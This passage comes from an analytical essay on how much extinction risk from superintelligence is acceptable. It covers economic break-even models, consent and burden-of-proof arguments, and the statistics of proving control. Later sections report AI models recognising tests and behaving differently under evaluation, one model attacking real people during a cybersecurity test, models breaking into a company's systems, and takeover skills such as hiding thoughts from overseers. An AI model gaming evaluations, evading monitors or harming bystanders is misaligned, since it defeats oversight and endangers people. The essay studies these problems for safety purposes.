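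The limit rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent with Jones's value of life and the same growth rates, discount rate and γ. Jones's value has better support, because economists estimate it from what people give up to reduce their own risk of death. The 0.28 percent limit is therefore weak evidence that a cost-benefit calculation rules out nearly all risk.

Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI development. Even with a γ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would make up for that loss in about seven years, so the figure is less extreme than it sounds. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. Their calculation gives the value of removing the risk, but it doesn't show whether more research would remove it.

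### The people who die during a delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the dangers widely known, has since examined what people would lose by avoiding them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery and will die without it. This differs from the comparison others have made to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette can expect to go on living.

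He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. V is then 1,400/40, or 35, and building superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, V would be 60/40, or 1.5, and the limit would be 33 percent.

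These limits treat every extra year as equally valuable. By that standard, a coin toss between dying immediately and doubling one's remaining years is a fair bet, but Bostrom accepts that few people would take it. Some of his later calculations give less weight to extra years, which makes longer delays worthwhile.

Most of the paper is about when to build superintelligence. During a delay, safety research lowers the risk, but some people die of other causes. Bostrom calculates the delay that gives people now alive the most total years of life. The table gives some of his results before any discounting.

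| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom assumes everyone has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. That roughly equals the loss from that year's deaths, so only a short delay is worthwhile. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a point, which isn't enough to justify a delay.

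However, 2.5 percent is about three times the real death rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's eight billion people. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but overstates deaths in the next few years. At the real rate, it would be worth waiting until the risk from AI fell to about 6 percent. If the risk started at 20 percent and research cut it by a tenth each year, that would take roughly a decade instead of eight months. The best delay would be somewhat shorter because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

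Bostrom suggests developing the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. In some scenarios, he assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months of the pause. The plan also requires developers to be able to stop at that point, which competition might prevent.

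In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and on Bostrom's account older people generally have more to gain from an early launch because they have less time to wait.

Häggström's reaction is easier to understand if people care about more than their own lifespans. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics objected that the calculation ignores people's wishes for their children and for humanity to continue. A defender answered that people have fewer children than ever and keep burning fossil fuels, and cited a survey in which participants, when asked plainly, did not find extinction uniquely bad. One critic replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Bostrom himself said that he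 wouldn't endorse the paper's perspective as a complete view, but thought it might be one part of a reasonable one.

### Counting future generations

If only people now alive count, a one-year delay that leads to 62 million deaths is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. If ten million billion people might live in the future and each counts equally, the same delay is worthwhile even if it cuts the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2003 to conclude that even a very long delay in technological development could be best if it made humanity more likely to survive.

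Someone who counts future generations still has a reason not to wait forever, because another disaster might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021) weighs this danger against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year and superintelligence would remove this danger. If the risk from AI starts at 10 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, humanity should wait about 22 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily other assumptions could make it rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

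In Jones's model, the effect of giving the future more weight also depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI raises only consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because a catastrophe would destroy a long future that was going to be prosperous anyway. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, partly because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. The acceptable risk stays high even without that effect. For example, if the same number of people were born each year and AI doubled their lifespans, twice as many would be alive at any time. Someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would then set V at 2 and accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

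### The value of waiting

The break-even formula compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A government that could build it later should also consider waiting, even if the risk today is below the break-even level.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent now, and waiting would cut it to 1 percent but lose 2 percent of the value of success. If immediate success is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0, going ahead now has an expected value of 0.90, and waiting has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. Going ahead is better only if waiting would lose more than one eleventh of the value of success, about 9.1 percent, since 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.90.

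The longest worthwhile delay depends on how much value is lost each year. It is just under four years if the loss is 2.5 percent a year, as in Bostrom's simple model, and about 12 years if the loss is 0.8 percent, the real death rate.

Waiting is much less attractive if safety research is slow. If the delay cut the risk only from 10 to 9 percent, it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the value of success by less than 1.1 percent. Nobody knows how fast research would reduce the risk, and Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99 percent a year.

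Waiting can help even if it makes no system safer, because people may learn which systems are dangerous. Suppose a 10 percent risk means that one design in ten would certainly kill everyone and the other nine are harmless. If a year of testing identified the dangerous design, its developers could abandon it. When Bostrom adds tests to his model, the best plan is to launch early if a system passes and to wait if it fails. The tests raise the expected value by at most 3.6 percent, but he assumes that they are infrequent and not very sensitive. They would help even less if AI systems behaved well only when they detected a test.

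*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) summarises Jones's paper and extends its model by adding the option of a pause. In August 2025 Houlden announced that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best choice. In the corrected results, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Slowing AI research might also delay advances by less than its supporters expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for the delay when the resources available for research grow at a steady rate. The formula implies that permanently halving the share of those resources used for research delays any given advance by less than the resources' doubling time. If the resources doubled every year, the delay would be less than a year.

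### Putting a price on extinction

The $10 million value of a life comes from choices about small risks. A worker who demands an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death acts as if a life were worth $10 million, but would not agree to certain death for that sum. Jones extends this value to risks thousands of times as large, which everyone would face at once. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones says this view could justify lower limits than his.

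Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for the difference. When one person dies, others can still have children, but nobody would be left to do so if the whole species died. People may therefore be right to accept larger risks to themselves than to humanity.

Another difficulty is choosing the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner's earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), derives discounting from the chance of death. People who might die next year have a reason to give later years less weight, and a chance of extinction has the same effect. A 3 percent annual risk of extinction would add 3 percentage points to the discount rate. This lowers the calculated value of the future that extinction would destroy, so the greater the risk, the less reducing it appears to be worth. Without any discounting, an endless good future has infinite value, and no finite benefit could justify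 even a tiny risk of losing it. The choice of discount rate is therefore partly an ethical judgement about how much the future matters.

Adding up everyone's wellbeing also hides who gains and who bears the risk. A person whose life would not improve has a V of 1 or less, so under the formula no risk is acceptable for that person, however much others gain. Poorer people may have more reason to accept the risk, provided they share in the growth. In Jones's first model, with a γ of 2 and a 2 percent annual risk, an American with average consumption should want the AI switched off at once, while anyone who consumes less than about 86 percent of the average should want it to run. Adding up wellbeing cannot determine whether the poorer group may impose the risk on the richer one without its consent.

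Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, rather than either group, will make the choice in practice. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. By Growiec and Prettner's figures, a leader with a γ of 1 would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction, even if almost everyone else would refuse it.

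## The argument that no probability is acceptable until control is shown

The economists' models let someone build superintelligence once the risk is low enough for the expected gain. Some safety advocates think nobody should have that permission yet. They want developers to show first that people would keep control of such a system, and they do not accept an estimate, however low, in place of that evidence. Step by step, the argument is:

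1. A superintelligent system may be dangerous from training onward, before anyone releases it.
2. If people lost control of it, they might never be able to undo the result.
3. Nobody can yet show that people would keep control.
4. The people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.
5. Nobody may expose others to a possible irreversible catastrophe without their agreement and without showing beforehand that control would hold.
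6. Therefore nobody should train such a system, whatever probability of catastrophe anyone gives.

Advocates rarely state the rule in step 5, but the conclusion depends on it. The earlier steps only describe the situation, so someone could accept them all and still think the risk is worth taking.

The claim about training matters because many safety rules apply only when a product goes on sale. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible harms, but that is too late if the danger starts in the laboratory. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that staff have to run a model and interact with it to test it, so they would discover that it was dangerously good at manipulating people only while it had the chance to manipulate them. The OpenAI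 models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were also being tested. The claim is less convincing for training in which a model only predicts text, because the model then has few ways to affect the outside world.

Extinction and permanent disempowerment are irreversible by definition, but people dispute whether losing control of a superintelligence would lead to either. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing it, but Bensinger and colleagues think this method wouldn't work for superintelligence. A theory about how a superintelligence behaves when it could seize power can only be tested by giving it that opportunity, and a wrong theory might kill everyone. More hopeful people expect weaker systems to fail first, in ways that people can survive and learn from.

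The least disputed step in the argument is that control has not been shown. Hubinger said in September that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Reed (2026), who interviewed Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, reports that Irving thinks that the companies' methods might work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

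### An estimate too high for almost any threshold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the essay by Bensinger and his co-authors, can reach the conclusion without a rule about who has the burden of proof. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Almost any risk threshold would rule out a risk that high, except in calculations like Bostrom's, which would allow up to 97 percent for the sake of much longer lives.

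MIRI's position still involves a threshold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report by its staff, compares several courses the world could take and finds that all except a halt to dangerous AI development "appear to carry an unacceptable risk". In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out some decisive engineering task if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. This is far more risk than the limits for nuclear plants allow, because he was comparing it with a default in which he expected everyone to die. He also thought that anyone who could get the risk that low could probably get it below 5 percent with slightly more effort.

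Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later argued in a book that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. A reviewer for Lawfare objected that this depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. A defender of the book replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that its thesis is about what will happen, not about how confident readers should be. That describes the book fairly, but readers deciding what to do still need to ask how likely the thesis is to be true.

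They do not have to be sure of it, though. Suppose a reader gives each of the three questions an even chance of a bad answer and treats the answers as independent. The risk from building superintelligence is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, which is a higher risk to humanity than most people would accept. With a 10 percent chance of a bad answer to each question, the risk falls to 0.1 percent, about what the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project believed. MIRI's argument can therefore persuade people who are only moderately pessimistic, but it won't persuade those sceptics, and it doesn't show that the probability is irrelevant.

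### Placing the burden of proof on the builder

The best-known demand for evidence before building is the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be ..." and strong public support. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that autumn that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right.

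Neither condition includes a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can both sign. The words "will be done" also cover the builders' conduct. If researchers found a reliable method of control but companies were likely to skip it to save time, the first condition would not be met.

ControlAI, a campaign group, takes a similar position. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its founder, Miotti (2026), wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". If the burden of proof is on the builder, governments have no reason to wait, because the lack of evidence for control is already reason enough to act. The group also distrusts the companies' own thresholds. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written with Miotti, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI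 had dismantled the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out that one model's hacking abilities merited its most dangerous rating.

Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, signed the Statement but calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He describes it as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes the Statement as "calling for superintelligence research to stop".

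Both descriptions fit for now. Selling an untested drug is likewise illegal, though nobody would say that the government has banned the drug. The two descriptions would no longer both fit if a company offered good evidence that its system had a one in a hundred million chance per year of escaping control. Russell could let that company proceed, because he wants developers to prove that the risk is below an acceptable level. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official whose comment also appears in Hardin's release, could not, because he says nobody should unleash the technology until its developers "know" that it "cannot escape human control".

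### Consent

Häggström argues partly that it is wrong to risk other people's lives without asking them. He imagines a taxi taking a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks. Writing in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, Häggström observed that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

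Häggström asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He says there have been no such elections so far. In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto, but he does not want to extend that veto to everyone a technology affects. A single refusal could then stop any large project, including the kinds that have made people richer and healthier.

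Polls give some idea of what voters would say. In an American poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the existing, unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll doesn't show this, because some of the other 95 percent could want both regulation and a race, or have no opinion. Americans also couldn't consent on behalf of everyone else, though their refusal would matter a great deal because the leading companies are American.

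The right to refuse a risk includes the right to accept it. A well-informed electorate that wanted cures for diseases might approve a 5 percent risk of extinction. The objection about consent would then be much weaker, even though nobody had shown that control would hold. The Statement avoids this result by requiring scientific consensus as well as public support.

Whether someone needs permission to impose a risk also depends on its size. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small chance of death every day, and few people think this wrongs the pedestrians. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, or to an AI model with the same chance of ending civilization. He thinks the highest acceptable risk lies somewhere above that figure.

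The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named this limit the "Faust parameter" and set his own at 2 percent, because humanity faces other threats that AI might remove. Under the break-even formula, his limit implies that success would make the future about 2 percent better. Häggström does not give his own limit, but he places it far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49 percent.

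Häggström therefore combines consent with a threshold for risk and a burden of proof on developers. He thinks they must demonstrate "that the risk is small" before they deploy a model, but they don't have to show that there is no risk.

Supporters of superintelligence can respond to the point about consent by saying that people with fatal illnesses have not agreed to a prohibition either. The best answer from advocates of a prohibition is that it leaves those people with a danger nobody created, whereas a company that builds superintelligence creates a new one. Many people think creating a danger is worse than failing to remove one, but this will not persuade someone who cares only about how many people die under each policy.

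### Unproven and impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who puts the risk at 99 percent, holds that people cannot control superintelligence even in principle. If he is right, scientists could never honestly reach the consensus that the Statement requires, and its prohibition would be permanent.

One argument for this position starts from a theorem in computer science that no single procedure can examine every possible program and correctly decide whether it will ever behave in some specified way. But engineers can choose a program that is simple enough to check, and people routinely prove facts about particular programs. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that anyone will invent a universal test for dangerous AI, but it does not show that every superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

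Taken literally, the claim is also too strong. Bensinger and his colleagues acknowledge that people could in theory keep a superintelligence from doing harm by burying it deep underground with no network connection or human contact, but they add that it would then be useless. A defender of Yampolskiy's position would therefore have to argue that no system could be useful, superintelligent and controllable at once. Bensinger and his colleagues do not go that far. They expect that people could in principle build AI without the defects that make present methods so dangerous, though learning how might take several generations of researchers.

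Even if control were impossible, catastrophe would not be certain, because a superintelligence that nobody could stop might still treat people well. Anyone who argues from impossibility to a prohibition must therefore also claim either that good treatment is too unlikely to rely on, or that people should not put themselves at the mercy of a machine even if it would be kind.

Campaigners often move without noticing between the claim that nobody yet knows how to control advanced AI and the stronger claim that nobody ever could. In Hardin's release, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore makes the weaker claim when he speaks of machines that "nobody knows how to control". The actor Stephen Fry makes the stronger one in the same release, saying that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. An opinion article in Scientific American predicts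 that AI "will become inscrutable and uncontrollable". It calls for development to stop until people have had a proper conversation about safety, but if the prediction is right, that conversation will not make it safe to resume.

The advocates' best reply is that they don't need to claim control is impossible, because the weaker claim that it hasn't been shown is enough to advise against building today. The two claims do lead to different advice about research, since paying people to work on control makes sense only if they might succeed. The difference also matters for public trust, because a government that promised a temporary prohibition while believing control to be impossible would be misleading its voters.

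### Whether missing proof makes the probability irrelevant

When nobody can show that control would hold, the probability of catastrophe is unknown, but it still matters. No company can guarantee that its next ordinary chatbot will always stay under control. People who argue that no probability is acceptable until control is shown still object much more to superintelligence, because they think it is far more likely to cause a catastrophe, so they are using a rough probability to decide where to apply their rule.

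Their best reply is that choosing a rule is different from applying it. A learner may not drive alone before passing the test, even if she is an excellent driver and says so. Legislators considered how dangerous untrained drivers are when they made that rule, but the police officer who stops her doesn't have to estimate her chance of a crash. Similarly, governments could decide that superintelligence is dangerous enough to need a licence, and a regulator could then turn away a company that offered only its own low estimate of the risk. Nuclear licensing in Britain already works this way. This makes sense when applicants have reasons to understate the danger and outsiders can't check their figures.

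The reply supports a weaker claim than that the rule should hold whatever the estimate. If everyone believed the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion, there would be little reason to keep the rule, just as nobody needs a licence to ride a bicycle.

In his October 2026 essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) relies on a probability estimate while coming close to dismissing it. He gives about a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and says that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks an AI would need only four skills to do it: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from humans, and planning with other AI agents. He adds that companies already train their systems in skills very close to these.

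Irving uses his figure, which he does not claim is precise, to convey that the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved. He expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause in AI development now.

The unresolved debates alone don't justify a pause. If Irving put the risk at one in a billion, the same debates would hardly be a reason to stop an industry. The debates also don't justify an estimate of even odds. Bensinger and his colleagues point out that a person who will either win or lose the lottery does not have a 50 percent chance of winning. Irving may have better grounds for his figure, since he also considers what AI systems could do, what they would be motivated to do and how people would respond.

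But his argument does not depend on an accurate figure. In the invented example of a burdensome pause and a less burdensome safeguard, the pause was the better choice at any risk above about 8 percent. If the example's figures were real, estimates of 20 percent and 80 percent would both favor the pause, and arguing further about the number would waste time.

A pause might not settle the debates, however. Irving expects what Reed calls a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so experimental results from weaker models might not hold for stronger ones. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan in which one company stops training and resumes if the others don't follow. Nobody who considered every probability unacceptable could agree to that. Irving is comparing the risks of different policies, and he thinks the present one is among the worst.

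### The number inside a standard of proof

Advocates who ask for a demonstration of control have to say how reliable it must be. An absolute guarantee is impossible, because even a mathematical proof about a machine relies on assumptions about the hardware and the world. Any demonstration therefore has some chance of being wrong, and anyone who accepts one accepts that chance.

Suppose a sound demonstration removes the danger completely. The remaining risk is then the chance that the demonstration is unsound, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound.

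| Confidence that the demonstration is sound | Risk if an unsound one leads to catastrophe 10% of the time | 50% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 99.999% | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

A regulator who approves a system when 99 percent sure of the evidence is accepting up to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If several companies each get approval this way, the risks add up, as they do with Häggström's 2 percent.

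The Statement's test of "broad scientific consensus" has the same feature, because broad agreement need not be unanimous. If nine scientists in ten were satisfied and the tenth expected extinction, a government would have to decide how much weight to give the tenth. The signatories also differ over how safe is safe enough. Russell asks for "adequate" measures, while Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", including through malicious use, a standard that hardly any useful tool meets.

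Yudkowsky has tried to avoid probability estimates of catastrophe. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces his complaint that people trade these estimates like astrological signs. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. One reader asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the probability to 50 percent, 10, 1 or 0. Another suggested reducing the risk from AI to about the background risk of nuclear war, which would still set a probability threshold.

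A defender of Yudkowsky's question compared it to asking how to fix a door. The answer is to replace the broken hinge, and nobody insists on knowing the probability that this will work. Another participant replied that fixing doors is far easier than predicting the future. In 1920, for example, people could have discussed which policies would help keep peace between France and Germany, but asking them for the minimum policy that would prevent an invasion for 50 years would only have confused them.

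Advocates have a better defence in the way courts work. Jurors convict a defendant when they have no reasonable doubt, without agreeing on a percentage. Some number is implicit in their verdicts, since they sometimes convict innocent people, but nobody has to estimate it to hold a trial. A standard of proof for AI could work the same way. The uncertainty would also be about a published demonstration, which expert critics could check for mistakes and test by repeating its experiments.

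Even a careful demonstration may leave doubts. The three physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air found it very unlikely, but Häggström notes that they ended their report by admitting to "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and recommending further work. A rule that required certainty would not have let anyone go ahead based on that report, but a rule that required strong evidence, open to checking by experts, might have allowed it.

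### Ordinary technologies and the precautionary principle

The rule against unproven systems is a form of the precautionary principle, which allows or requires action against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes a strong interpretation from a weak one. Under the strong interpretation, whoever creates the danger must prove that it is acceptable. The weak interpretation allows a state to restrict a risky activity without full evidence but does not require it to. It can help protect a state from claims under international trade law, but it would not oblige any government to prohibit superintelligence.

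To support the strong interpretation, the article cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent at the International Court of Justice in New Zealand's case over French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party causing the danger should carry the burden of proof because it may hold most of the information about that danger. This reasoning only partly fits AI companies, which know more than outsiders about their current models but, like outsiders, don't know how to control superintelligence. A stronger reason to place the burden on them is that they are choosing to create the danger and expect to profit from it.

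Critics of the strong interpretation, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, object that it would forbid almost everything, even many precautions, because every course of action carries some risk. People adopted electricity and aircraft without first proving they would be safe, and engineers learned from the fires and crashes.

Advocates reply that their rule covers only dangers that humanity could not recover from. It doesn't cover a plane crash, which kills the people on board but leaves investigators to find the cause. This restriction excludes most of the critics' examples, but not all, since crossing a street might set off a chain of events that ends in a world war. Häggström gives the example of the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914. The rule therefore has to be limited to dangers that are credible as well as irreversible, and deciding what is credible requires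 a rough judgement of probability. Advocates can point out that some of the people building superintelligence put the risk at 10 percent or more. Those estimates may be poor, but they are far higher than anyone's estimate of the risk that crossing a street leads to catastrophe.

Stopping may also cause irreversible losses. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The user says that investment drives much of the current progress, and that the momentum will be hard to recover once investors lose confidence. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that if the technology is as good as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting. She compares the worry to someone who is on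 fire and refuses water for fear of never getting warm again.

Grace's argument is stronger, because even wolajacy expects cheaper computing to keep advancing AI in the long run, which suggests a delay rather than a permanent loss. But a long delay is irreversible for the people who die during it. Advocates can reply that humanity would survive those deaths and could still build superintelligence later. Whether that reply is enough depends on how much one values humanity's survival beyond the lives of the people in it.

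A broader prohibition would give up more of AI's benefits. The Statement covers only superintelligence, so companies could still develop AI tools for medicine and science. Häggström argues that nobody knows beforehand which model will be the first with truly dangerous abilities, so it is sanest to assume that it is the next one. A prohibition on that basis would stop many harmless systems. A narrower one would stop fewer but might take effect too late, and choosing between the two again requires some judgement of how likely the danger is.

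### What survives

Yampolskiy's version is the least secure because nobody has established that control is impossible, though the case for waiting does not depend on impossibility. MIRI's version is valid for anyone whose estimate is above their threshold. But it is as uncertain as the estimates, so it can't settle the dispute between people who put the risk at 50 percent and those who put it at 0.1 percent.

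The consent version still holds as an objection to who is making the decision. Under it, company leaders have no right to accept a serious risk of extinction for everybody else, even if their calculations are correct. But it does not rule out building superintelligence, because an informed public could choose to take the risk.

The burden-of-proof version of the argument is the strongest, provided its defenders give up the claim that no number matters. They must accept that the danger has to be credible enough to justify a special rule, and that even a demonstration of control that satisfied them would leave a small risk. They must also show that waiting is less dangerous than building. They can then defend the narrower claim that no existing estimate of catastrophe, high or low, gives a company sufficient grounds to train a superintelligence. If nobody can say what evidence would be sufficient,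 the rule becomes a permanent ban, and its defenders would have to justify it as one.

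## What a demonstration of control would have to contain

A developer required to show in advance that people would keep control of a superintelligence could offer test results, mathematical proofs, or a safety case that combines them with other evidence. Safety advocates want this evidence before training starts, when there is no system to test yet. Tests can support a decision to use a system, but they support a decision to train one only if results from weaker systems carry over to it. A proof about the computer that will confine the system, or about a program that will check its actions, could be completed before training.

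### How many tests would be enough

Suppose testers run a system n times, the runs are independent of one another, and the system never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1 percent. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if the system fails once. The bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test, which is different from estimating how often the system fails.

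Developers can do this many runs in parallel. If each run took an hour, one copy of the system would need about 340 years to complete three million runs, but 10,000 copies could finish in under two weeks.

However, the bound applies to one run, and companies might give a popular system 100 million tasks a year. At one failure per million tasks, it would fail about 100 times a year. That may be tolerable if a failure means an error in a spreadsheet, but not if a single failure could cause permanent loss of control. To keep the chance of even one failure in 100 million tasks below 1 percent, the failure rate would have to be below one in ten billion. Showing that would take 30 billion runs without a failure.

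The runs also have to be independent. Copies of a model are the same software, so repeating a situation adds little evidence. If the three million runs consisted of 3,000 situations repeated a thousand times each, and the situation largely determined what the model did, the testers would in effect have only 3,000 runs, which would give a bound of 0.1 percent.

The formula also doesn't help if the tests differ from real use. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed. They note that tests of AI systems are often poor at predicting behaviour in real use and at measuring abstract tendencies such as deception. They conclude that existing tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. In one of their examples, researchers found out only after a system's release that it gave dangerous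 instructions whenever users put the request in an unusual form.

Results are even harder to carry over from one system to a more capable one. A model that lacks the skill to break out of a secure computer will pass three million escape tests, whatever it would do with that skill. Those tests put no limit on how often its successor would escape, because the successor can do things the older model couldn't. The developer can rerun the tests on the successor, but only after training it and while interacting with it, which is the exposure Häggström warned about.

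### Tests that a model recognises

Clean runs are also poor evidence if a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published findings on this in December 2026. In 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

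A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and the figure comes from a single set of tests. But it is high enough to matter for the 3/n bound. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96 percent of three million runs. Only the other 120,000 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the bound is 3/120,000, or one in 40,000. The testers would need 75 million runs to get back to one in a million.

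Even 75 million might be too few, because the runs in which the model detects no sign of a test are not a random sample. An opportunity to take over a company's computers probably looks more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does. In the most dangerous situations, testers may therefore never see how the model behaves when it detects no such sign.

Recognising tests would be harmless if a model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected one. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this "evaluation invariance" and notes that Anthropic encourages it in the document that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic also checked for it with tools that read some of a model's internal states. These tools linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts from the behavioural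 audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

A model that suspects it is being tested might become more careful or less careful, and the 43 percent could include both. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. One way to estimate the effect would be to give the model pairs of situations that differ only in how much they resemble a test. This requires situations the model believes are real, and those become harder to create as models get better at spotting artificial ones.

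Suspecting a test everywhere, even in real use, might make a model behave well everywhere, but an incident in July 2026 shows why developers can't rely on this. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

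A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the attacks, because the model often attacked even when it would acknowledge, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss every bad result as play-acting while counting every good one in the model's favour.

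### A checker for every program

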